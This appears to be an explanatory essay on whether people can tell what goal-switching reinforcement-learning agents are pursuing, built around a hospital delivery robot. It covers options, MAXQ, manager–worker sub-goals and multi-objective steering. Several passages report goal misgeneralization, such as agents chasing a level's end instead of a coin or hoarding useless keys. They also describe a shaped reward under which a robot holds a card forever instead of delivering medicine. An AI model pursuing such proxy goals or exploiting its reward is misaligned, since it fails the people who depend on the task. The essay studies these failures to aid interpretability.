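# Whether people can tell what a reinforcement-learning agent with sub-goals is trying to do

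## Rewards, goals and what an observer can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers call the program, together with any body it controls, an agent. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a number, called a reward, that marks success or failure. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more frequent. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, and to control robots and vehicles. People who share a space with such an agent can see what it does, but not its rewards or the computation behind its actions. Whether they can still tell what it is trying to do depends partly on them and partly on what "trying" means for a trained network, which is far from obvious.

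### A robot at a fork

Suppose, for example, that a hospital delivery robot is at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to the pharmacy, with a cabinet of key cards on the wall just before the door. The right branch leads to a ward and, beyond it at the far end, the robot's charger. The robot's job is to take a card from the cabinet, use it up opening a medicine locker in the pharmacy, and carry the medicine to the ward.

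At each time step, the robot receives a *state*, which describes where it is, how full its battery is, and whether it holds a card or medicine. It then takes an *action*, such as turning left. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that gives the action (or the probability of each action) in every state. The *reward function* is the rule the designer wrote for scoring each step. Here it gives 10 points when medicine reaches the ward and nothing at any other step.

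Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so many agents learn an estimate of what each action will bring in the long run. This estimate is the *Q-value*, the expected sum of future rewards after an action, with later rewards counting for less. In slightly simplified notation, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, define it as

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

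where s is the state, a the action, r₁ the reward on the next step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot is at the fork with medicine on board, the ward is three steps to the right, and the run ends with the delivery. Turning right is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Turning left adds one step out and one step back, so the delivery comes on the fifth step and the value drops to about 6.6. A robot that takes the action with the highest Q-value turns right. Q-learning, a standard training method, learns such values by moving the old estimate, after every step, part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The result at the fork is a pair of numbers with no explicit reference to the ward.

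### The claim about hidden goals

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) asked what a reinforcement-learning agent would have to explain to people. ("Broad-XAI" is their name for explainable AI that combines several decision processes into one explanation suited to the listener.) They begin with the ordinary case, an agent with a single goal that its designer fixed in advance. Users often know the goal already or work it out by watching the agent for long enough, and otherwise the developer can tell them, so explaining that each action serves the goal adds little.

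Many agents have more than one goal. Some divide a task into *sub-goals*, which help them reach a further goal, and work through them. Others balance several *objectives* and can switch between them. A cleaning robot, for example, should tidy the room quickly but also avoid breaking anything delicate. Dazeley and colleagues conclude that the aim behind such an agent's behaviour is "not automatically going to be known" to the people it affects, and want explanations to report which goal is active and why.

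If an agent has one fixed goal, its action a depends only on the state s, so a = π(s), where π is the policy; if it has several, the action also depends on the currently active goal g, so a = π(s, g). An observer sees a and much of s, but never g. Something inside the agent sets g, perhaps a battery reading that has crossed a threshold or a sub-goal just completed. Dazeley and colleagues call this internal state the agent's disposition, but *goal-selecting state* is a safer name because "disposition" usually means a lasting tendency.

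While the robot's goal g stays fixed, everything a porter sees it do adds to the evidence about g. Once g can change, yesterday's trips are evidence about the goals the robot had yesterday. A left turn may be a trip for a card or a trip to the pharmacy, and a right turn may lead to the ward or the charger. After watching a hundred trips, the porter knows how often the robot has made each kind but still can't be sure which kind it is making now.

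This claim is modest, and it rests on argument because the 2021 paper is a survey with a conceptual framework, not an experiment on observers. The claim also allows for goals that are only partly hidden. For example, a robot that turns right with medicine on its tray is probably going to the ward.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers fitted a regression to about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two, using three distances measurable from a picture of the maze. The regression predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", cutting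 errors by a bit more than a third. The surroundings can therefore reveal something about what the agent will do, but the regression had thousands of examples to learn from, which a passer-by would not have.

Even when people know an agent's goal, they may not understand every action it takes. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol, everyone watching knew it was playing to win, but the move still baffled them. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built the program, reportedly could not explain the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. Telling people the goal also helps only if the agent is guided by the goal its designer specified, and training does not guarantee that.

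### Four meanings of "the agent's aim"

"The agent's aim" can refer to at least four things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most accessible of these is the *designed reward*, the reward function as somebody wrote it down. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes reward as the standard way to represent a goal in reinforcement learning. This rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that an agent's goal amounts to maximising accumulated reward. On Abel and Ho's account, a reward function conveys a ranking of policies from better to worse. The numbers have no meaning on their own, so giving the hospital robot 20 points per delivery instead of 10 would not change its goal.

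Abel and Ho restate a theorem from earlier work by Abel and others that in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function based only on the current state can express. For example, suppose the hospital lets the robot keep to either side of the corridor, as long as it stays on the same side for two successive stretches. Only left-left and right-right are acceptable. For left-left to score above left-right, keeping left in the second stretch must earn more than keeping right, but for right-right to score above right-left, keeping right there must earn more than keeping left. Both conditions can't hold unless the state also records which side the robot chose earlier. The designed reward may therefore fail to express what the designer wanted even before training begins.

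Training produces a network that may contain something that functions as a goal, called the *encoded goal*. Mini and colleagues looked for one halfway through their maze network, in a layer of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Eleven of the channels tracked the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze, without retraining. The researchers also replaced the eleven channels' values with values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the choice point in 40% of mazes when the cheese in the other maze was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The edits gave only partial control, and moving the actual cheese redirected the agent better than any of them did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not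 found.

A third approach uses only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is legitimate to ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it. The paper scores a goal by how much better one predicts the agent's actions by supposing that it pursues that goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. Its example is a mouse that moves towards cheese with probability 0.8, and the same calculation applies to a robot that turns towards the ward eight times in ten. If one supposes that the robot is going to the ward, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 per choice, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A robot that always turned towards the ward would score 0.69,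 the maximum for a choice between two actions. The goal with the highest score is the *best-predicting goal*.

Its weakness is that two goals that lead to the same actions get the same score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem with an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In ordinary levels, they could not tell whether it was trying to move right or to reach the wall that closes each level. They therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

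The last item is the *predicted outcome*, what the agent expects to follow from its action. This can't be read off the Q-values, as Yau and colleagues show with a task in which two different routes both lead to a reward of 2. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from that number which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues therefore keep a second record during training, a "belief map" of how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the map by the rewards and adding up the results gives the Q-value. The match is exact when the agent stores its values in a table that starts at zero, but this isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

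In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped drawing cards early. Its map put too much weight on going bust after another card, so the map was a poor forecast of the game but a correct account of why the agent stopped.

At least one agent with no explicit world model makes such predictions and acts on them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent of this type that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. From its internal activations they could decode where it would walk and which way it would push each box, many moves ahead. They then edited those activations to make it prefer a needlessly long route. In the network's last layer, the edit worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random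 edits of similar size. Dazeley and colleagues had doubted that ordinary agents make such predictions, writing that an agent with no model of its surroundings is essentially learning a habit and not a goal. That claim now looks too sweeping, though Bush and colleagues acknowledge that whether agents in general make such predictions remains open.

In the hospital, all four can differ at once. Langosco and colleagues studied a similar case in a maze game, where an agent earns reward only for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. They trained it where chests outnumbered keys two to one, then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Suppose the hospital trained its robot when key cards were scarce, in runs that usually ended with a flat battery, and has since filled the cabinet, and the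 robot still turns left at the fork.

| Meaning of "aim" | Where one would look | A possible answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Designed reward | The designer's code | Medicine delivered to the ward |
| Encoded goal | The network's activations, and what happens after an edit | Key cards |
| Best-predicting goal | A log of turns at the fork | The pharmacy, which predicts each left turn as well as the cabinet does |
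| Predicted outcome | A belief map from training | A long stop at the charger |

Each answer is correct about the thing it describes. A nurse who hears only "it delivers medicine" will be puzzled all afternoon.

Better training can narrow these gaps. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that domain randomisation, the standard practice of training in randomly varied environments, still produced agents that pursued a stand-in goal in grid worlds. Training methods that focus on the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, though not perfect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals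 to agents. It studies a language model navigating a grid and argues that researchers must examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

### What people nearby need to know

How much people in the corridor need to know about the robot's goal depends on what they are doing. A porter pushing a bed has to know which way the robot will turn in the next few seconds, so that one of them can give way. The goal that best predicts the robot's movements is enough for this, even if the network encodes something else. Helping the robot requires knowing more. A nurse who thinks it is trying to get medicine may bring it a packet from the pharmacy, only to see it go back to the cabinet for another card. Someone deciding whether to stop the robot has to know what it will do if left alone and why that goal is active now, because stopping it on its way to the charger may leave it blocking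 the corridor with a flat battery.

In their review of the field, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) point out that joint work can fail when people lack an adequate mental model of the machine they are working with. If a robot on a search-and-rescue mission leaves a task unfinished, its human partner has to understand why before deciding how to respond. Dazeley and colleagues mention a robot in an emergency ward that should keep out of the way of a doctor in a hurry. When it does, anyone who hasn't noticed the doctor would think it had abandoned its errand for no reason.

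Observers can learn an agent's aim from its behaviour or from an explicit explanation. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats these as complementary. Behaviour that an observer can interpret communicates the intention implicitly, and an explanation is used when behaviour fails to communicate it. Each raises an empirical question. The first is whether observers can infer the aim from behaviour alone, and soon enough to be useful, which depends on what roboticists call the *legibility* of the behaviour. The second is whether, when observers cannot infer the aim, an explanation can state it truthfully, given that "the aim" might mean any of four different things.

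## How agents acquire sub-goals

The hospital robot receives its only reward at the end of a delivery, and from that it must learn that it should have turned left for a key card dozens of steps earlier. In ordinary ("flat") reinforcement learning, information about the reward has to travel back through all those steps, so long tasks are slow to learn. Hierarchical reinforcement learning shortens the path by dividing the task into pieces, each with its own stopping point. Many of these stopping points are sub-goals, which the agent pursues because reaching them helps it reach a further goal. A designer may write the sub-goals down, a program may search for them, or a network may produce its own. An observer may also see sub-goals in an agent that has none built in. A truthful explanation to a porter depends greatly on which of these has happened.

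### Sub-goals that a designer writes down

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard definition of an *option*, a piece of behavior that an agent can choose as a unit. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy that gives the actions while it runs, and a stopping condition β(s), the probability of stopping in state s. A "fetch card" option could start whenever a robot has no card, steer the robot to the cabinet, and stop with probability 1 once the robot holds a card. The robot can then make one decision, whether to fetch a card or go to the charger, instead of thirty decisions about individual actions.

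However, Dietterich (2000) points out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that an option can specify an amount of effort or a course of action rather than a condition to achieve. For example, "Drive forward for twenty steps" ends wherever the robot is after twenty steps. A screen showing that label would tell the porter what the robot is doing, but the robot isn't trying to reach any particular place.

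In MAXQ, Dietterich's own method, the programmer sets the sub-goals before training. For each subtask, the programmer supplies a condition for finishing, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a score for each state in which it can end. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask. In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with four marked stops has to collect a passenger at one stop and deliver them to another. The taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for a delivery. The programmer divides the job into Get and Put, which both use the subtask Navigate(t), where t is one of the stops.

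While the taxi drives, the program keeps a stack of the subtasks in progress. When the taxi is heading to a passenger at the red stop, the stack would contain Root (the whole job), Get, Navigate(red) and North. Read in reverse, this is nearly an explanation in English: the taxi is going north to reach the red stop, to pick up the passenger, to complete the trip.

The method also splits the value of each choice in two:

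Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the larger task, a the subtask chosen within it, V the reward expected during the subtask, and C the reward expected from finishing the larger task afterwards. Suppose the passenger is three moves away and wants to go five moves further. Ignoring discounting, Get is worth −4 (three moves and a pick-up) and the rest of the trip is worth 14 (five moves, a put-down and the 20 points), which makes 10 in total. Getting the passenger loses points and is worthwhile only because of what follows. An agent pursues a sub-goal, by definition, because it serves a larger goal, but few agents record that reason so clearly.

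A bystander could not work out everything on the stack from the driving. During Get, the policy can ignore the passenger's destination, which Dietterich recommends because it speeds up learning. The taxi's approach to the passenger therefore gives no clue about where it will go next. The drive to the red stop also looks the same whether the taxi is collecting someone or dropping them off, so the bystander has to see whether a passenger is on board.

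Even with the stack on display, an explanation can credit the agent with a purpose it doesn't have. The agent learns the best way to do each subtask, which may not be best for the whole task. If the robot's subtask is to leave the ward by either of two doors, it will learn to use the nearer one, even when the other leads to the pharmacy, unless the designer scores the doors differently. An observer could correctly say that the robot is leaving the ward to get to the pharmacy, but not that it chose that door for that reason. Dietterich also shows that a trained agent can often do better by choosing afresh at every step instead of finishing each subtask. Such an agent may drop a sub-goal halfway, so the label on the screen would be reliable only for the current step.

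People can usually understand designer-written sub-goals because a person chose their names. But a name describes what the designer intended the subtask to do, so a subtask called Get would keep its name even if its policy had learned nothing.

### Sub-goals that a program discovers

MAXQ can't learn its own hierarchy, so later researchers have looked for ways to find sub-goals automatically. A natural candidate is a *bottleneck state*, one that many successful routes pass through, such as the doorway between the corridor and the pharmacy. "It is heading for the doorway" is easy to understand, but a bottleneck in the angles of a robot's arm would be much harder to describe.

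Demin and Ponomaryov use a more general criterion in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*. Their program looks for states that, once reached, make the agent's later plans succeed more often. They tested it on a grid containing numbered types of item, which the agent can pick up only in order. The agent isn't given this rule, but uses a record of its moves to learn how likely each action is to have a given effect. It then chains these effects into plans and scores each plan by multiplying the probabilities.

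Suppose the agent plans to pick up an item of type 3 by turning towards it and then stepping onto it. Turning always works, but stepping onto the item picks it up only one time in five, because the agent usually lacks an item of type 2. The plan therefore scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the agent follows the same plan only after it has picked up type 2, the score rises to 1. The program then adds "has picked up type 2" to the conditions it can express and makes it a sub-goal. It can repeat the procedure to find sub-goals of that sub-goal, to any depth.

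This fits the definition of a sub-goal very well, because a state is listed only if it helps the agent achieve something later. One could tell a nurse that the robot needs a card before it can open the locker, which would also explain why it is getting the card. But such readable wording depends on sensors that already report things like "item of type 3 to the right". The method is also limited to discrete environments, and the experiments so far are preliminary.

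A neural network can also produce readable sub-goals if its outputs refer to things people can see. *A Novel Approach to Curiosity and Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Interpretable Sub-Goals* (van Rossum, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that crosses a grid with a locked door and sees a 5 × 5 patch of the grid. One network selects a cell in the patch and an object that should be there, and another controls the agent's actions to bring this about. In the illustrated run, the first network chose the yellow key in the agent's own cell, then the locked door in the cell in front of the agent, then the green exit in the agent's own cell. The researchers translated these as picking up the key, going to the door and going to the exit.

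Making the sub-goals readable did not reduce performance much. On the largest grid, the agent's mean score was 0.92, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for two other methods that reward exploration and 0 for a standard agent without such a reward. On the next largest, the standard agent did best, with 0.94 against 0.88. Van Rossum and colleagues expected users to understand the agent's decisions and trust it more, but they did not test this with users. The translation is easy only because each cell holds one familiar object. With a camera image as input, the same method would select a pixel and a colour for it, and a sub-goal such as "make this pixel yellow" would explain very little.

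### Targets that are points in a vector space

A robot with cameras and joint sensors has no ready-made list of cells and objects to choose from. Manager–worker systems therefore express sub-goals as lists of numbers. Every few steps, a manager network outputs a target vector g, and a worker network earns more reward the closer it brings the robot's encoded state to g. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives the worker's reward as

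r = −‖φ(s) − g‖²

where φ is the encoder, which turns a state into a vector, s is the state the worker has just reached, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. If g is (5, 5) and the encoded state is (2, 1), the reward is −(3² + 4²) = −25. A step that changes the encoded state to (3, 1) raises it to −20. The worker thus gets feedback at every step, while the manager learns from the reward for the whole task.

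Telling the porter that the robot is bringing its encoded state to (5, 5) would be accurate, but it would help only if the numbers were positions on a floor plan. Sometimes, some of the numbers are positions. In Zhang's experiments with simulated multi-limbed robots, the researcher represented each state by selected coordinates and joint angles. A person could at least point to the coordinates on a map.

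If the encoder is also learned, the target may not match any place or object. The manager can output any point in the space, but the states the robot can be in may cover only a small part of it. Suppose φ maps an L-shaped corridor onto an L-shaped curve. A target in the empty area between the two arms corresponds to no position in the building, and the worker can at best stop at the nearest point on the curve. Encoders also discard information, so a single point may represent being at the ward door both with and without medicine. Nothing in the training ties a coordinate to a property that people have a word for, so one number could mix battery charge, speed and distance from the wall.

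Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, go further and describe g as "an identifier to a low-level behavior" that the manager can activate, rather than as a state to reach. A target on the far side of the ward wall may be the best way to get the robot to turn right quickly, even though it will never pass through the wall. To explain what the robot is doing, one would have to report what g makes the worker do, not the location it nominally refers to.

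A code that no human could read might also meet their criterion for a good encoder, because the criterion only concerns performance. In the simplest version, where the manager picks a new g at every step, the criterion requires that for any action the robot could take, some g leads the worker to an action with nearly the same effect. If the probabilities of the resulting states never differ by more than ε (in a standard measure called total variation), the system loses at most 2γR·ε/(1 − γ)² in long-run reward, where R is the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, that is 180 × R × ε.

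An alternative is to use the robot's whole observation as the target. The manager would then output a camera image of what the robot should see, which one could at least show to a nurse. Nachum and colleagues note that this is difficult to scale because producing such images is very hard.

The timing of the targets causes a separate problem, because the manager replaces g after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the worker has reached it. If every target is thirty steps away and a new one comes every ten, the worker covers a third of the distance and then heads somewhere else. It could spend a whole shift without reaching a target, and the manager would still receive its full reward as long as the robot delivered the medicine. Each target that matches a possible state would still count as a goal, since a goal only has to organise behaviour at a given time. But a porter who hears that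 the robot is "heading for the linen cupboard" would reasonably expect it to arrive there. The general direction of successive targets would be more useful to him than any single target, but somebody would have to work it out because the manager doesn't store it.

Zhang's work addresses the related problem of targets that the worker cannot reach. Straight-line distance is often misleading, because two points on either side of a wall may be close together as vectors but a long walk apart. His method, G4RL, records in a graph which states have followed one another, trains a second encoder to give connected states similar codes, and adds this similarity to the rewards of both manager and worker. It improved two existing manager–worker systems on simulated robot tasks but took about twice as long to train. It assumes that moves are reversible, though it also helped in some tasks where not all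 of them were. Taking walls into account when setting targets makes the robot more likely to reach its destination, but the targets still have no names. Some researchers avoid this lack of names by building agents on sub-tasks that people already use.

### Sub-goals that only an observer describes

The Q-learning robot at the fork has no options, no stack and no manager. Still, anyone who watches it take a card, open the locker and carry off the medicine will describe a series of sub-goals. A nurse would understand that description at once, and it may predict the robot's movements well, so in these respects it is better than an accurate report of a vector.

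A description in terms of sub-goals may not correspond to anything in the robot. The training code specifies only states, actions and rewards. The robot may still have sub-goals, since researchers have found plan-like representations in flat networks, as in the Sokoban agent. But someone who says "it wants the card so that it can open the locker" after seeing a few trips is guessing how the robot would behave if the locker were already open.

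### Keys and chests

That guess can fail, as it did in the keys-and-chests experiment that Langosco and colleagues first published in 2021. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Every key was worth collecting because there was always a chest left for it. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still routinely collected every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it went to the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already has, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. Langosco and colleagues plot the fall in reward but don't report how often either behaviour occurred, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how common it is.

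The useless trips reduced the agent's discounted reward only slightly. Its discount factor was 0.999, so a fifty-step detour before the last chest lowered the value of that chest by about 5%.

Whether the keys were a sub-goal depends on what "because" means in "pursued because reaching it helps". Training strengthened the agent's habit of collecting keys because keys opened chests, and that remains true of its history whatever maze it is in. But it isn't true that the agent collects a surplus key because that key will open a chest. For anyone who needs to predict or correct the agent, the present matters more than the history, so it is best to call something a sub-goal only if the agent would stop pursuing it once it stopped helping. On this reading, the surplus keys were a goal but not a sub-goal. It is unclear whether the keys were a sub-goal during training, because collecting them in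 those mazes always helped the agent open chests.

The agent may instead have treated keys as a means to opening chests and misjudged how many it would need. Chests never ran out during training, so the network didn't need to learn to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. The reported behaviour doesn't rule this out, but the agent also went to the on-screen display of keys it already held, which is evidence against it.

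Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for telling a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a set of fixed reactions to what is in front of the agent. In a simple grid world, the test gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They did not apply the test to keys and chests, and it would not have shown whether the agent treated keys as a means or an end, because collecting them is goal-directed in either case.

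Later research has mostly focused on preventing such errors. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and others repeated the coin experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. The error was harder to prevent in a task with keys and chests. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a simulated mouse was trained mainly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, it collected too many keys unless about a tenth of the training mazes were like the test mazes.

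The paper's theory explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. If each maze is worth between 0 and 1 and only 1% of mazes distinguish the two goals, an agent that fails in all of those loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct these failures.

The remedy is to train more on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which requires knowing that score. When the program estimated it from the highest score so far, one of the more advanced methods did worse in keys and chests than standard training, because the agent rarely happened to get a high score when chests were scarce. When the program calculated the best score exactly, the same method still worked even with only one revealing maze in 100,000.

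Langosco and colleagues had specified the reward correctly, but an agent can also pursue a means instead of the goal because the designer rewarded the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In a hospital version, the robot waits 100 steps on average for an order, then spends one step holding a card, which loses 1 point, and one step delivering the medicine, which earns 20. It therefore averages 19 points per 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

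Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by giving 1 point for each step with a card in hand instead of subtracting 1. A robot that keeps delivering earns 21 points per 102 steps, about 0.21 per step. A robot that holds the card forever earns 1 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to never deliver anything. By the designer's original standard, that policy scores −1 per step, the worst possible result. Such bonuses are common. Marklund and colleagues argue that reward functions learned from people's choices have the same flaw, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

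### Telling a means from an end

In both cases, the way to find out is to change whether the card helps and see whether the robot still goes for it.

| Change | If the card is a sub-goal | If the card is a final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the medicine locker open | Goes straight to the medicine | Still visits the cabinet |
| Put out ten cards for one locker | Takes one | Keeps collecting |
| Hand the robot a card at the start | Skips the cabinet | Goes to the cabinet anyway |
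| Empty the cabinet and open another route to the medicine | Takes the other route | Keeps looking for cards |

The results can be less clear-cut than the table. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test of the first kind, in which the researchers prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to cross a grid one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The agent treated the key mostly as a means, but was still somewhat drawn to it when it had no use.

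It also matters that the useless item takes extra effort to get. When the researchers offered two equally short routes with a key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This suggests a bias, since an indifferent agent would do so about half the time, but even an agent that values only the exit loses nothing by taking that route. An agent may also fail a test because it has not detected the change. A robot that fetches a card for an open locker might value cards, or its sensor might be unable to tell an open locker from a closed one. To distinguish these explanations, one would first have to check that the robot reacts to open lockers in some other situation.

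All of this requires someone who can open lockers and fill cabinets. A porter sees only what happens on an ordinary day, and as long as every locker is shut and cards are scarce, a robot that needs cards will make the same trips as one that merely collects them.

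## How agents switch between objectives

Fetching a card and opening a locker are sub-goals of the delivery, and each ends once the robot has done it. The hospital also wants the robot to avoid running into people at all times. The robot often has to trade off speed and safety. A robot that balances them may change its route without having completed a sub-goal or learned anything new.

### A value for each objective

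A designer could simply add the objectives together into one reward before training. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, warn that this may oversimplify the problem. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate. At each step, the agent receives a vector of rewards (a list with one number per objective), and it learns a vector of Q-values to match:

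Q(s, a) = ( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) )

Here Q₁ estimates the future reward for delivery and Q₂ the future reward for safety. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine and can take two routes to the ward. The direct route, through a crowded waiting area, scores 10 for delivery and −6 for safety. A detour along a service passage scores 7 and −1. Neither route is better for both objectives, so the agent needs another rule to choose.

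The rule may multiply each objective's score by a weight and add up the results. It may instead set a threshold, such as a safety score of at least −3, and have the robot take the fastest route that meets it. Or it may rank the objectives in strict order of priority, as in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so that a less important objective only breaks ties on the more important ones. With safety first, the robot would take the detour however slow it was.

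With weight w on delivery and 1 − w on safety, the totals are:

- Direct route: 10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6
- Detour: 7w − (1 − w) = 8w − 1

The direct route scores higher than the detour only if w exceeds 0.625. At w = 0.7, the direct route scores 5.2 and the detour scores 4.6. At w = 0.5, the scores are 2 and 3, so the robot takes the detour.

The choice of rule can also prevent an agent from ever choosing some routes. A third route worth 8 for delivery and −4 for safety would beat the direct route only if w were below 0.5, and the detour only if w were above 0.75. So no weight would make the agent choose the third route, but a safety threshold of −4 would.

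### The same corridor, a different turn

In this example, w is the goal-selecting state. Suppose the hospital's software normally keeps w at 0.7 but lowers it to 0.5 for an hour after a near miss. A porter in the waiting area sees the robot come through on Monday but turn off on Tuesday with the same medicine on its tray. If he assumes that the robot always weighs speed against safety in the same way, he can't find a weight that fits both days, because Monday's trip implies that w is above 0.625 and Tuesday's implies that it is below. He will probably conclude that the robot is unreliable, although anyone who could read w would have predicted what it did on both days.

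The porter can't predict a switch either, because lowering w from 0.9 to 0.65 doesn't change the route, but lowering it from 0.63 to 0.62 does.

### Steering towards a balance

Some agents switch objectives based on their average results so far. *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001) starts with the example of a controller that runs a cooler when the average temperature so far is above the desired range and a heater when it is below. The same idea extends to several objectives, with the designer specifying a target region for the average rewards. Each time the agent returns to a reference state, it compares its averages with the target. If they fall outside the region, the agent follows the policy that pushes them towards the region's nearest point until it returns to the reference state.

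Suppose the robot checks its averages whenever it starts a trip from the pharmacy, and the targets are at least 8.2 for delivery and at least −3 for safety. Always taking the direct route would miss the safety target, and always taking the detour would miss the delivery target. The robot therefore has to mix the two routes, and its first choice is arbitrary.

| Trip | Average so far (delivery, safety) | Falls short on | Route taken |
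|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing yet | Direct |
| 2 | 10, −6 | Safety | Detour |
| 3 | 8.5, −3.5 | Safety | Detour |
| 4 | 8, −2.67 | Delivery | Direct |
| 5 | 8.5, −3.5 | Safety | Detour |

After five trips the averages are exactly 8.2 and −3, and if the robot breaks the tie by choosing the direct route again, the pattern repeats. The corridor is the same on trips 3 and 4, and only the running average differs.

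Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, developed this idea into two algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering. Both alternate between fixed policies, and both did substantially better than any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. w-steering requires advance knowledge of which states the agent is sure to revisit. Q-steering works without this knowledge and did far better when it was unavailable. The researchers also tried Q-steering on a battery in a home with solar panels. In another test, a person looked at a plot of the best available trade-offs and moved the agent's target while the agent was learning.

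Dazeley and colleagues describe Q-steering as giving an agent a "desire" to change objective that often grows while it pursues its current one. For the hospital robot, this "desire" is the gap between its average and its target. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) report in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies that vary over time or act partly at random can treat objectives more fairly than fixed ones. A designer who banned switching to make the robot easier to understand might give up some performance.

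### Making the active objective readable

A designer can instead make the goal-selecting state easy to find. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a robot that takes food to cats in a shelter. Each cat's request has its own policy. At regular intervals the policies submit bids, and the highest bidder controls the robot for a set number of steps. To discourage inflated bids, the system penalizes policies in proportion to their bids, though in one version it penalizes only the winner.

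The outcome of this auction depends on each policy's *control gain*, which is its expected reward if it wins control minus its expected reward if it loses. Suppose the policy for a cat on the left has an expected reward of 9 if it wins and 2 if it loses, for a gain of 7. The policy for a cat on the right has expected rewards of 10 and 8, for a gain of 2. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, if the penalty and the maximum bid are set suitably, the policy with a clearly larger gain wins whenever the bids are in a pure equilibrium, meaning that no policy could do better by changing its own bid. The robot therefore goes left, even though the right-hand policy has the higher expected reward.

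The program records which policy is in control, and the researchers show this in their videos. A shelter visitor who couldn't see the display would have to guess from the robot's path. The display only partly explains why the robot turns, because how much a policy gains from control depends on where the other cats are. If the cats all crowd into one corner, each policy loses little when another wins control.

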